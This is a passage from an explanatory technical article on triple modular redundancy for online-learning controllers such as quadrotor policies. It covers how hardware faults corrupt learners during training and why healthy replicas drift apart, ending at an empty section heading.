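# Running several instances of an online-learning controller and voting on their outputs: protection, costs and shared errors

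## What it means to run a learning controller in several instances

Redundancy is an old technique for computers that must keep working when a part breaks. Engineers install several copies of the part, and the system acts on the output that most of them produce. The same can be done with a controller that keeps learning while it controls a vehicle, an aircraft or an industrial plant. A fault in such a controller may spoil not only its current command but also what it has learned, and therefore every later command.

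### Control loops and online learning

In a control loop, sensors measure the state of a machine, a controller compares that state with the desired one and computes a command, and actuators such as motors or valves carry out the command. The sensors then measure the result and the cycle repeats, at a fixed rate if the controller is digital. The time available for one pass, from sensor reading to command, is the control period.

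In most controllers, the rule that turns states into commands doesn't change during operation. When the rule is a neural network, engineers call it a policy, and the numbers that define it are its parameters. Online learning means changing those parameters during operation, using the data that operation produces. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025), the running example here, describes a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that does this. Its software runs three processes in parallel. The first issues commands 50 times a second (a control period of 20 milliseconds) and records the flight. The second trains a small network on the gap between the acceleration predicted by a simple physics model and the drone's actual acceleration. Wind or an added payload widens this gap. The third simulates flights with the corrected model, calculates how each policy parameter should change,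 and sends the new parameters to the first process. The policy adjusts to an unfamiliar disturbance within 5 seconds of training. In hovering tests under a large disturbance, its average error was 0.105 metres, compared with 0.231 metres for a competing neural controller whose parameters stay fixed in flight.

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the case for online learning in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*. They argue that a fixed policy depends on a model of the machine that soon becomes inaccurate because of wear, a draining battery and complicated airflow, and that its designers have to leave wide safety margins. Their drone kept training as it flew and raised its peak speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds of flight. This kind of learning takes the machine near the limits of stability, where, they warn, even a minor deviation in control can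 end in catastrophic failure.

A controller can sometimes adapt without changing its parameters. The drone in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) recovers within about a second when a familiar wind returns, because an auxiliary network identifies the wind from recent flight data and the policy responds with its parameters unchanged. When the drone meets conditions that were never in its simulator, the policy has to train on real flights, which changes its parameters lastingly and can make it better or worse. In one such test, the error fell from 52 to 24 centimetres over two rounds of training and later to 12.

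### Faults, errors and failures

The terms failure, error and fault are used here as Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define them in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. If interference flips a bit in the drone's memory and leaves a wrong value in one of the policy's parameters, that wrong value is the error. If the drone then veers off its path, that is the failure. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, a wrong parameter that matters only in a strong crosswind can remain in the network through an hour of calm flying.

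Conventional flight controllers recover from many such upsets without any special provision. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008), a NASA introduction to the field, explains that a control law computes its output from periodic sensor readings and a relatively small internal state, so new readings overwrite much of the corrupted memory. A learner loses most of this protection because sensor readings do not replace its parameters. The policy of Pan and colleagues has two hidden layers of 512 units each, with more than 260,000 parameters between those layers alone. Each training update adjusts the parameter values left by the previous update, so a corrupted value stays in the policy unless later training happens to correct it.

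An instance is one running learner with its own parameters. A replica is an instance meant to be identical to the others, with the same code, inputs and parameters. An engineer can also run instances that differ on purpose, for example in their starting parameters. The voter compares the instances' outputs and passes on one result. Three instances with a majority vote form triple modular redundancy (TMR), which masks the failure of any one instance.

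### One control period with three instances

The Zurich drones carry a single learner. Suppose that an engineer gives one of them three replicas and follows the system through 20 milliseconds.

At the start of the period, all three replicas receive the same estimate of the drone's position, velocity and orientation. Each runs its policy and produces a command of four numbers: a total thrust and a rotation rate about each of three axes. Suppose two replicas command a thrust of 9.8 metres per second squared, just enough to hold the drone up against gravity, while the third has a corrupted parameter and commands 14. The voter passes on 9.8, so the drone hovers and an observer would see no sign of the fault.

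Each replica then adds the flight data to its record and makes a training update, a step that ordinary redundant computers do not have. The drone carried out the voted command, so the outvoted replica must record 9.8 instead of its own 14. Otherwise it would train its model of the drone on a thrust that the rotors never produced. The vote discarded the bad command but did not repair the corrupted parameter, so the same replica may well be wrong again 20 milliseconds later. Until something restores that replica, the drone flies on two healthy replicas with no spare.

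The update does not have to finish within the control period. In the Zurich design, training runs in its own process, and the controller starts using new parameters when they are ready. In an experiment with a neural voltage controller, *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that online retraining finished on average only 0.285 milliseconds after the network became eligible to take control again, less than a tenth of a control period.

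### What the arithmetic promises

The standard calculation is more than sixty years old. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, took up a proposal by the mathematician John von Neumann and asked how much three modules and a vote improve on one. Let r be the probability that a single module works throughout a mission. The trio works if all three modules work, which has probability r³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3r²(1 − r). Adding the two gives the reliability of the whole:

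R = 3r² − 2r³

For r = 0.99, this is 2.9403 − 1.9406 = 0.9997. A single module fails in 1 mission out of 100, while the trio fails in about 3 out of 10,000. The gain is large because two modules must fail before the vote goes wrong, and two independent failures in the same mission are rare.

By the same formula, the trio is as reliable as one module at r = 0.5 and less reliable below that. At r = 0.4, its reliability is 0.35. If modules fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, r drops to 0.5 after about 0.7 of a module's mean time to failure, and from then on a single module would be more reliable. The same applies to a learner whose corrupted parameters persist, so voting protects the controller for a limited time, and something other than the vote has to repair the parameters.

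Lyons and Vanderkulk assume that the modules fail independently and, in the simplest version of the calculation, that the voter never fails. An imperfect voter is easy to include by multiplying the result by the voter's reliability. They took 0.999 as a reasonable value for the voting circuits of their day over one or two hundred hours. With a single voter of that quality, the trio in the example fails about 13 times in 10,000 instead of 3, and the voter accounts for most of those failures. Their solution was to triplicate the voter as well. There is no comparably simple fix when the modules don't fail independently. The formula leaves out any cause that makes all three modules fail at once, and any such cause adds its full probability to the risk of failure.

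### What the pattern catalogues say

Engineers collect remedies of this sort in catalogues of design patterns, which describe recurring problems, known solutions and their side effects. In *Design Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Armoush (2010) recommends TMR for systems with no fail-safe state, such as a drone in the air, which cannot simply switch off when a part breaks. The pattern masks a random fault in one channel without losing input data. Because the three channels are identical, the design work costs about as much as for one, but the hardware costs three times as much and the voter adds a small delay. The failure of a single shared sensor or a single voter can still bring down the whole system. According to Armoush, the main drawback is that the pattern does not suit systematic faults such as design mistakes, because all three channels contain the same mistake and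 the system keeps producing invalid data.

*Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, applies the idea to AI components. Its example is a pair of identical brake controllers whose output the system accepts only if they agree. It lists the benefits as fault tolerance, greater safety and greater human control, because a person can review results that failed to reach consensus. The drawbacks it lists are higher operating cost and slower execution. The entry overstates the benefits, because two components have no majority to settle a disagreement and no operator can review a command within 20 milliseconds. CSIRO also offers the pattern as protection against AI components that make unethical decisions. It may well help if the cause is a hardware fault in one copy, but if the bad decision comes from the training that both copies share, both will make it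 and the consensus rule will let it through. The known uses in the entry are the paired chips in Tesla's driving computer, Waymo's duplicate braking, steering and positioning hardware, and a Baidu minibus with redundancy from sensors to algorithms. CSIRO does not describe any of them as learning on the road.

Both entries cover components in general, and neither addresses parameters that change between votes. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019), a survey of automated driving, is more relevant because it covers monitors for neural networks and voting among different algorithms. Some of those monitors check whether operational data have drifted from the training data. That check assumes a fixed training set, but an online learner keeps adding to its training data.

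### Five premises

To carry the promise of the formula over to a learner, an engineer has to rely on five premises.

1. Faults strike the instances separately. The calculation multiplies probabilities, which is legitimate only for independent events. A common power supply or one bug in the training code is enough to break the premise.

2. Healthy instances agree. Conventional replicas meet this condition by running the same program on the same inputs. Learners must also make the same training updates and put the results into service in the same control period. In a design like the Zurich one, where training ends when it ends, two healthy replicas can fly on different parameters for a while, and their commands will differ although neither is at fault.

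3. The voter can tell right from wrong. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered binary outputs, where three votes always yield a majority. Thrust is a continuous quantity, so three commands may all differ, and the designer has to decide how large a difference still counts as agreement. Too strict a tolerance rejects healthy instances, and too loose a one admits corrupted ones. The voting logic can itself be wrong: most of the problems that came to light in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter, were defects in the logic that managed its redundancy, as Butler recounts.

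4. The vote arrives in time. Within one control period the system must distribute the sensor reading, wait for enough instances to answer, compare the answers and issue a command. A correct command that comes late can be as bad as a wrong one.

5. What the majority has learned is safe. A vote establishes agreement among the instances and nothing else.

The fifth premise has no counterpart in the 1962 analysis, which defines a module that has not failed as correct. A learner can be free of faults and still learn something harmful. An example comes from a crewed aircraft, a modified F-15B that NASA and Boeing flew from 2006 to 2008 with a neural network that learned in flight and adjusted the control commands. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) describe the programme in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*. The network improved pitch control in the tests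 of structural damage. In the tests of faulty control surfaces, the results ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's motion reinforced each other. Nothing in their account suggests a computer fault. Three replicas of the network would presumably have produced the same commands, and a voter would have passed them on. Protection against this has to come from outside the vote, for instance from a safety monitor, which is a simpler, fixed component that checks the learner's commands and can override them.

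The premises are also hard to satisfy together. The easiest way to make healthy instances agree is to make them identical, but identical instances have the same weaknesses. Building them differently makes a single cause less likely to corrupt them all, but healthy instances then no longer agree exactly. The voter has to distinguish commands that differ because of a fault from those that differ because two sound learners learned different things.

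## How faults corrupt a learner during operation

Three instances protect a controller only while faults strike them separately. If a fault begins in the memory or processor of one instance, the two healthy instances should be able to outvote it. How much protection this gives depends on what the fault does to that learner and whether it spreads to the others.

### A wrong command and a wrong update

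A wrong command lasts for one control period. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, tested how bit flips affected a simulated robot that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Flipping bits in a register that affected only a single step barely changed the robot's success rate, because later moves made up for the bad one. The robot failed more often when they flipped bits in the memory that held the policy, because every later move used the wrong values.

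The robot in that test had finished learning. In a learner that is still training, a fault can also enter through the calculation of an update. This is easiest to follow in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The learner keeps a table with one value for each action in each situation, its estimate of the reward to come, and normally takes the action with the highest value. After each action it revises one entry:

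new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × target

Each Q-learning update moves a stored value toward a target by a fraction α, the learning rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The target is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the best that can follow. Slooff, Etim and colleagues deliberately induced hardware faults in learners running on a microcontroller (*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, 2026). They point out that each update keeps only a fraction 1 − α of a wrong value. At α = 0.7, three updates remove 97% of an error. At α = 0.1, the rate in their traffic-signal controller, removing 90% takes 22 updates.

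In practice the error can last much longer. The learner corrects an entry only when the machine returns to the situation it covers, and until then it uses the wrong entry to compute targets for neighbouring entries. If the fault makes an action's value too high, the machine also tends to choose that action more often, which changes the data the learner collects. A neural network has no such simple formula, because each parameter affects the output in many situations.

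### Flipped and stuck bits in memory

How much harm a flipped bit does depends on its position. Neural-network training often uses a 16-bit number format with eight bits for the exponent. In that format, flipping the lowest bit changes a parameter of 0.05 by about half a per cent, while flipping the top exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁷.

For their main experiments, Wan and colleagues flipped random bits during one training episode (one attempt at the task). The learner used either a table or a small neural network, with all values stored in 8 bits. They repeated each grid experiment 1,000 times to reduce the margin of error to 1%. Low rates of bit flips early in training did almost no harm and occasionally helped, perhaps because a little noise made the robot explore more. Higher rates late in training destroyed the learned policy and left little time to relearn it. The late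 faults are the relevant ones for a controller in service, because it normally starts work with a good policy that faults can damage.

A stuck bit is a memory cell that holds 0 or 1 whatever the learner writes there, so no update can repair it. In the neural network, bits stuck at 0 had a negligible effect up to a rate of 0.7%, while bits stuck at 1 spoiled training at 0.2%. Most of the network's parameters are close to zero, and their stored form contains about seven 0s for every 1. A bit stuck at 1 is therefore likely to make a small parameter large. In the table, the two kinds of stuck bit differed little in effect. The learners often worked around a stuck bit, for instance by choosing a route that avoided the affected square. Above a certain error rate, however, 1,000 more episodes did not clearly improve the results and sometimes worsened them.

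The same pattern appeared in a simulated drone that steered by camera through indoor spaces. The drone had been trained beforehand and kept adjusting the last two layers of its network in flight. It flew a shorter distance before colliding when more bits flipped or when the flips happened later. When one bit in a thousand was stuck, bits stuck at 1 cut the distance severely, while bits stuck at 0 cut it moderately.

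The learners usually recovered from bit flips. After flips in the 900th episode, both kinds of grid learner eventually returned to a success rate above 95%, though the table needed about twice as many episodes as the network. To speed up recovery, Wan and colleagues monitored the learner's reward. If it fell by more than 25% within 50 episodes, the learner temporarily took more random actions to recover a good policy. With this change, almost all flips before episode 800 became harmless, and the effect of stuck bits fell by 10%. The remedy is reasonable in a simulator, but a vehicle in service would steer badly for up to 50 episodes and then act more randomly.

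Their other remedy is for a policy that has finished training. It records the range of the parameters in each layer, widens it by a margin of 10%, and skips any operation on a value outside the widened range. This doubled the success rate on the grid under bit flips and lengthened the drone's flights by 39%, while adding less than 3% to the running time. An online learner never has a final range, so the engineer would have to move the limits during operation or set them wide enough to let some corrupted values through.

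### Errors in the update itself

Most neural networks learn from a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and relative size of the change each parameter needs. Silent data corruption can make this list wrong without triggering an error. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training small language models. Flips during the calculation of the model's predictions mostly caused no lasting harm. Flips during the calculation of the gradient did far more damage, and the gradient's overall size jumped from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. On average, each injected fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. A processor defect may also cause repeated faults. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), which covers permanent and intermittent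 faults, small disturbances of this kind can accumulate over a long series of updates.

A result too large for its number format overflows and becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity then gives NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. The decay described above doesn't remove an infinity, because 0.9 times infinity is still infinity. Slooff and colleagues left one infinite value in the 512-entry table of their traffic-signal controller, which went on learning at a simulated junction. Accumulated waiting time rose from about 133 to 19,500 seconds. The infinity spread to only about 20 entries, but these were the entries for the long queues that the failing controller kept producing. The controller did not recover within 100 episodes, or 23 days of simulated traffic.

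Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard against extreme gradients, can cause a missed training step. When a gradient's size exceeds a limit, clipping multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by that size. If a fault makes the size infinite, this factor is zero and the new data have no effect. Altenbernd and colleagues explain that the parameters then move only by momentum, the average direction of earlier steps, which may be out of date.

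The opposite mistake is to repeat a step. In Q-learning with α = 0.1, applying the same update twice moves an entry 19% of the way to the target instead of 10%. Both mistakes leave plausible values and would hardly harm a single learner, but they make replicas differ from one another. *Identifying and Mitigating Errors in Gradient Aggregation of Distributed Data Parallel Training* describes the same problem among processors that train one model together. After silent communication errors, the processors apply inconsistent updates and gradually drift apart, which slows training or keeps it from converging.

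The optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, has a memory of its own. The widely used Adam optimiser stores two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square, and computes

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched clipping off, a single corrupted gradient drove v to infinity. Every later step for the affected parameters was then zero, and training stalled. A drone with this fault would fly on with its last good parameters and seem healthy until the wind changed. A finite error in v also lasts a long time, since at the usual setting, which keeps 99.9% of v at each step, half of the excess remains after about 690 steps. Comparing the replicas' parameters would not reveal the fault at first, because the parameters are still correct.

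### Learners that exchange parameters

In the studies described so far, each fault stayed in the learner where it began. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) studied federated learners, which train separately but regularly send their parameters to a server that averages them and sends the result back. It simulated 12 robots on grids, again with 1,000 repetitions, and 4 drones, with 100 repetitions. Late faults again did more harm than early ones, and the robots recovered from faults that occurred in the 900th episode if training continued long enough.

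Faults in the server did more harm than faults in one robot, because a server fault reaches every robot at full strength, while averaging dilutes a single robot's error. With 12 robots weighted equally, an error of 1.2 in one robot's parameter becomes an error of 0.1 in all 12. A majority vote would have discarded the error. An infinite value would remain infinite in the average and ruin every robot's copy of the parameter. Even with server faults, the groups did better than a single learner, and larger groups of drones withstood faults better than smaller ones. When the drones contacted the server less often, faults in a single drone did more damage and server faults did less.

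The remedy is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the server's parameters, which the server updates every five communication rounds. If one robot's reward drops by more than 25% for 50 episodes in a row (200 for the drones), the robot receives the saved parameters. If rewards drop for more than half the robots, the server goes back to the saved copy. This restored the success rate on the grid to more than 96% and the drones' average flight to more than 712 metres, and added less than 2.7% to the running time.

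Wan and colleagues also compared their checkpoint scheme with TMR in a model of drone performance. According to the model, the weight and power use of triplicated hardware would shorten safe flights by 9.3% on one drone and by 87.8% on the small DJI Spark. The comparison leaves out how quickly each method responds. A vote can stop a wrong command within the control period, while the checkpoint scheme acts only after 200 episodes of poor flying.

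Both studies are early work on random bit flips in simulated robots, and few later studies cover robots that learn on board. *BERRY* (2023) trains drone policies, partly on the drone, with bit errors injected into parameters and intermediate values, so that the policies tolerate the errors that occur when chips run at low voltage to save energy. This makes a single learner more robust without voting.

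Slooff and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a triplicated online learner. They gave the traffic-signal controller three copies of its table, chose each action by a vote among the copies, and held another vote after every update on the entry just written. Of 200 induced faults, 72 corrupted the table, and the vote repaired all 72. Voting did not help with the other 128, which halted the microcontroller that ran all three copies. They aimed none of the faults at the voting step and did not measure how traffic flowed under attack.

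### Evidence from faulty processors

Injected faults may not resemble real ones. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they silently produced wrong results. The researchers trained the same language models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. All healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference between a faulty machine's results and a healthy one's had to come from the hardware.

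On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. Errors came in bursts, and one machine trained correctly for 450 steps before its model began to diverge. The gradient error in any single step was small, at most 5.1% of the gradient's size, but over a whole run the parameters drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine. The training loss, the measure of error that engineers usually watch, stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's.

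The models drifted at similar speeds on most machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors merely push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the learning problem determines how fast the paths separate. They also adapted an existing language model to answer multiple-choice questions. Most of the adapted models were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine, but on one task the loss spiked on several machines. Training recovered when the spike came midway, but on one machine it came near the end and the final model scored zero, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model.

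The same mechanism should apply to small control networks, because those that learn from gradients use the same kind of arithmetic and often the same optimisers. A drone's tracking error could well look normal, as the loss did, while its controller's parameters drift.

Ma and colleagues cite a report from Meta of six interruptions caused by silent corruption during 54 days of training a model on about 16,000 processors, or roughly one for every 3.5 million processor-hours. At this rate, a drone with three processors would have one such event in about 130 years of continuous flight, but a fleet of 10,000 such drones would have one every five days. These figures are only a rough guide, because they include only the corruption that someone noticed and come from data-centre hardware, which isn't exposed to the vibration and temperature swings of a vehicle.

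Ma and colleagues found that how severely faults affected training depended on the task, so results for language models cannot establish how badly faults would affect a flight controller. A controller also learns from data generated by its own flying, unlike a language model, whose training text stays the same when faults corrupt its parameters. Corrupted parameters in a controller can therefore lead to worse data and then to worse parameters.

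### Whether learners heal themselves

Because learning corrects errors, a learner can repair most faults without help, and there is good evidence for this when faults are rare and the wrong values are finite. Altenbernd and colleagues varied how often they injected faults during 1,000 steps of training. The final loss was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in one step out of 1,000. It rose to 4.33 with a fault in one step out of 100, 4.77 with one in ten and 7.38 with a fault in every step. The model recovered as long as it had enough time between faults.

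Slooff and colleagues tested whether learners that estimate rewards as a weighted sum of features recover after one wrong value is inserted. When a finite value changed the policy, the learner recovered within 600 episodes in 23 of 23, 26 of 56 and 35 of 48 cases, depending on the design. After an infinite or NaN value, it recovered in only 10 of 84 cases. A simple check that rejects infinite and NaN values before the learner stores them would presumably prevent many of these failures, but Slooff and colleagues did not test one.

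The size of a fault's initial effect is a poor guide to whether a learner will recover. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into different parts of two small language models and compared the largest rise in loss with the rise that remained at the end. Faults in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to caused only a modest rise at first but the largest rise at the end. Faults in several other parts caused large spikes that faded. A plain control network has no attention mechanism, so its vulnerable parts would be different, but a designer who relies on visible spikes could still misjudge which faults do lasting damage.

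The more serious problem is that the controller has to keep steering the machine while recovering from the fault. A simulated robot that crashes starts the next episode undamaged. The drone of Pan and colleagues needs up to 5 seconds of training, or 250 control periods, to adapt to a new disturbance. If unlearning a corrupted parameter takes as long, and the drone meanwhile applies the faulty thrust from the earlier example (14 metres per second squared instead of 9.8), it would be 2 metres too high after one second and more than 50 after five. A working policy would reduce thrust as the drone climbed, so the real error should be smaller, unless the corrupted parameter also affects that reaction.

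Self-healing is more useful when combined with a vote. Two healthy replicas can fly the drone while the third recovers, so the third learns from data produced by good flying. Recovery leads to a good policy, but not necessarily the one the replica had before. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, models trained on faulty machines were about as accurate as the healthy model on one set of science questions, yet many of them answered 14 to 17% of the questions differently from it. Changing the order of the training data produced just as much disagreement. A healed replica may therefore fly well and still disagree with the other two. To make it identical to them again, an engineer has to copy the parameters and optimiser state from a healthy replica.

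### Which faults strike one instance and which strike all

The evidence partly supports the first premise. The defects that Ma and colleagues studied differed from machine to machine, which suggests that two processors will rarely have the same defect. But such defects often appear only under heavy load or at certain temperatures, and replicas in one housing do the same work and heat up together. Ma and colleagues compared each faulty machine with a healthy one, so their results do not show how often two processors begin to fail at the same time.

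Whether a fault stays in one instance also depends on what the instances share. In the triplicated traffic-signal controller, the program read the reward once and used it to update all three copies. A wrong reward would have caused the same error in each copy, so voting would not have detected it. The table assumes that each instance has its own processor, memory and power supply.

| Fault | Effect on the learner | Normally strikes | Exception |
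|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in a stored parameter | Wrong commands until training or a repair removes the error | One instance | All, if they read their parameters from a shared memory |
| Stuck bit | Updates cannot correct the value; training can only work around it | One instance | All, if they share the defective memory |
| Silent data corruption in a gradient | A wrong update, then drift that the loss may not reveal | One instance | All, if they average their gradients or parameters |
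| Numerical overflow | Infinity or NaN spreads through the parameters and seldom heals | One instance, if a hardware fault causes it | All replicas, if the training calculation itself overflows |
| Missed or repeated training step | Plausible parameters that no longer match those of the other replicas | One instance | All, if a common data source drops or repeats a record |
| Corrupted optimiser state | Learning stops or takes steps of the wrong size | One instance | All replicas, if shared data or code produced the extreme gradient |
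| Wrong reward or sensor reading from a common source | Every instance learns the same wrong thing | All instances | One, if each has its own sensor and computes its own reward |

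## Identical replicas and instances that learn separately

A learner that has recovered from a fault may fly well and still compute different commands from the other two. The voter receives only the commands, so it would treat this learner as faulty. Voting therefore depends on the second premise, that healthy instances agree. If they do not, the vote can exclude a good instance or produce no majority.

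An engineer can keep replicas identical bit for bit, so that any difference between them indicates a fault. If the instances start from different parameters or train on their data in a different order, the engineer can expect their commands only to be close.

### What identical replicas must share

Evangelisti, Barranco and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a node active replication schema for highly reliable distributed control systems*, describe a group of networked control computers that vote on their results. Their design requires replica determinism, which means that all healthy replicas have the same internal state, and the same inputs take them to the same new state and outputs. Replicas that start in the same state and receive the same inputs therefore stay identical for the whole flight. If they diverge at one step, they are no longer guaranteed to match afterwards, and in a learner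 the difference stays in the parameters.

A learner's state includes more than its policy. The optimiser's running averages, the recorded flight data and the number of completed updates all affect the next update, so they must also match across replicas.

Training also uses random numbers, for example to pick records from the flight data. Giving every replica the same seed (the number that starts a random sequence) is not always enough to keep them identical. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that anyone can repeat any training step on different hardware and get the same bits. They found that processors of different makes produce different sequences from one seed, and that on a graphics processor the numbers depend on how the software divides the work. Their generator computes each random number from the seed and a position in the sequence, so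 replicas with the same seed and position get the same number.

Training on the same records in a different order leads to different parameters. A drone keeps recording while it trains, so a replica that starts an update a millisecond early may miss the newest record. The rule for selecting data should therefore use record numbers rather than whatever has arrived so far. Donaghy and colleagues arranged their training text as one numbered sequence that does not depend on how many processors read it.

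Finally, the replicas must make the same number of training steps and start using the results in the same control period. If they simply trained until time ran out, they would usually complete different numbers of steps, because two healthy processors rarely run at exactly the same speed. In a design like the Zurich one, an engineer could fix the number of steps per update and let all replicas switch to their new parameters in, say, every fiftieth control period. A replica that isn't ready by then counts as faulty, so the interval must be long enough for the slowest healthy replica, which slows the learning. The prototype of Evangelisti and colleagues coordinates ordinary control programs similarly, with three computers that begin each phase of the control cycle at preset times on a synchronised clock. The phases last up to 5 milliseconds, and the computers started them within 5 microseconds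 of one another.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Replicas with the same data and the same program can still get different results if they add numbers in a different order. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, and the computer rounds after every operation. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, about seven decimal digits, so its rounding errors are far smaller, but they also depend on the order.

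A neural network consists largely of such sums. Each unit in the second hidden layer of the Zurich policy, for example, adds 512 products. Processors save time by splitting a sum among parallel lanes and adding the partial results at the end. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) explains that the number of lanes depends on the hardware, and that the software running the network selects one of several routines based on the processor's features. The network's designer determines neither. Two boards with different processors can therefore run the same program and produce results that differ in the last digits.

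Donaghy and colleagues list further causes. Some processors calculate a × b + c in a single operation that rounds once, while others multiply and then add, which rounds twice. Some processors also replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while others keep them.

Identical boards with identical software avoid most of these differences, and the healthy machines in the experiments of Ma and colleagues produced exactly the same results. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two remaining sources of variation. Some software chooses its routine by timing several candidates, so the choice can change from run to run. Some routines add partial results in the order in which parallel threads happen to finish. An engineer has to switch off both behaviours.

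Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order of the additions does not affect the result. Converting a network to 8-bit integers can therefore make its commands the same whichever routine computes them. This is easier for a network that has finished training than for one that is still learning, because training usually relies on updates much smaller than one step of an 8-bit scale.

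### Agreement on inputs

Exact arithmetic does not keep replicas identical if they start from different readings, and three altimeters will show slightly different heights. The replicas therefore exchange their readings and combine them by a fixed rule, such as taking the middle value. This works as long as every replica receives the same three numbers, but a component with a Byzantine fault may send different numbers to different replicas.

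Three participants cannot protect themselves against this. Suppose replica A reports a height of 10 metres to B and 12 metres to C. When B and C exchange the values they received, C reports 12 to B. B can't determine whether A sent conflicting values or C is misreporting. B has to use the 10 it received from A, because A would be healthy if C were the faulty one. By the same reasoning, C has to use 12. B and C are both healthy, but they now compute from different inputs.

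Adding a fourth participant, D, solves the problem. A sends its reading to B, C and D, each passes on what it received, and each then takes the majority of the three reports (or an agreed default if there is none). If A is faulty, the other three are healthy and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same result. If a recipient is faulty, A is healthy, and each healthy recipient holds at least two true reports out of three. The classical "Byzantine generals" theorem, published in 1982, generalises this result to f Byzantine faults, for which agreement without signatures requires at least 3f + 1 participants. Digital signatures lower the number, because C could not alter a message signed by A, and two conflicting messages signed by A would prove that A is faulty.

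A drone with three learners therefore needs a fourth participant or signed messages to survive one Byzantine fault. The fourth participant only has to relay readings, so it doesn't have to learn or fly. Evangelisti and colleagues instead want to restrict how a computer can fail, for example by checking the sender's identity, so that a faulty replica can at worst send a wrong value or send it at the wrong time. Under that restriction, 2k + 1 replicas tolerate k failures, so three are enough for one, provided the network delivers every message from a healthy replica to all the other healthy ones. This part of their work is unfinished. The standard network equipment they use confines most severe failures, but they found that they also need safeguards in software.

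These precautions matter more for a learner than for a fixed controller, because a learner stores the reading and may train on it many times.

### How a tiny difference grows

Whether a small difference between two learners matters depends on what training does to it. Take a single parameter w and suppose that the slope of the training loss near its present value is g + hw. The number h is the curvature, which is positive in a valley of the loss and negative on a ridge. With a learning rate η, one step changes w to

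w − η(g + hw)

Let two learners take this step on the same data, starting from w₁ and w₂. The constant g cancels when one subtracts one result from the other, and the gap between them becomes

new gap = (1 − ηh) × old gap

so its size is multiplied by |1 − ηh| at each step.

With η = 0.1 and h = 1, the factor is 0.9 and the gap shrinks. Even if rounding adds a new difference of 10⁻⁷ at every step, the total never exceeds 10⁻⁷/(1 − 0.9), or 10⁻⁶. With h = −1, the factor is 1.1. A gap of 10⁻⁷, roughly one rounding error in a number near 1, reaches 10⁻² in about 121 steps, because 1.1¹²¹ is just over 100,000. At one training step per control period, this takes 2.4 seconds. The gap also grows in very steep valleys, because the learner overshoots the bottom. With h = 25, its size grows by half at every step.

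A real network has many parameters, and the curvature differs between directions and changes during training. A rounding error usually has some component in a direction where gaps between the two learners grow, and that component soon makes up most of the gap. The formula holds only while the learners are close together, so it can show how they separate but not how far apart they end up.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tracked such a separation throughout training. They trained a 14-layer network to classify small images, then repeated the training after changing a single initial parameter by the smallest amount that the 32-bit format allows. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two passes and 10.42 after three. By the end of training,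 the networks were almost equally accurate again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

Networks with equal accuracy still gave different answers. In a larger test with 100 networks that initially differed by one such change, pairs of them disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. Networks with different random starting parameters, different data orders and other random variation disagreed on 10.7%. Given enough training, a one-bit difference between replicas can therefore make them disagree about as often as instances that were never replicas.

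Whether replicas drifted apart depended on the network's depth. Linear models, which have no hidden layer, stayed together throughout training and gave identical answers at the end. Networks with just one hidden layer separated, and the Zurich policy has two. The experiments began with untrained networks, whereas a drone normally takes off with a good policy and makes smaller corrections, so its replicas may well separate more slowly. But a late start gives only limited protection. When Summers and Dinneen introduced random variation after 50 of 500 passes, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the variation was there from the start.

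An engineer who wants identical replicas should therefore aim for bit-for-bit equality. A tolerance on parameter differences, such as one part in a million, would work only where those differences shrink over time, and nobody can count on that for a whole flight.

### Reproducible training in practice

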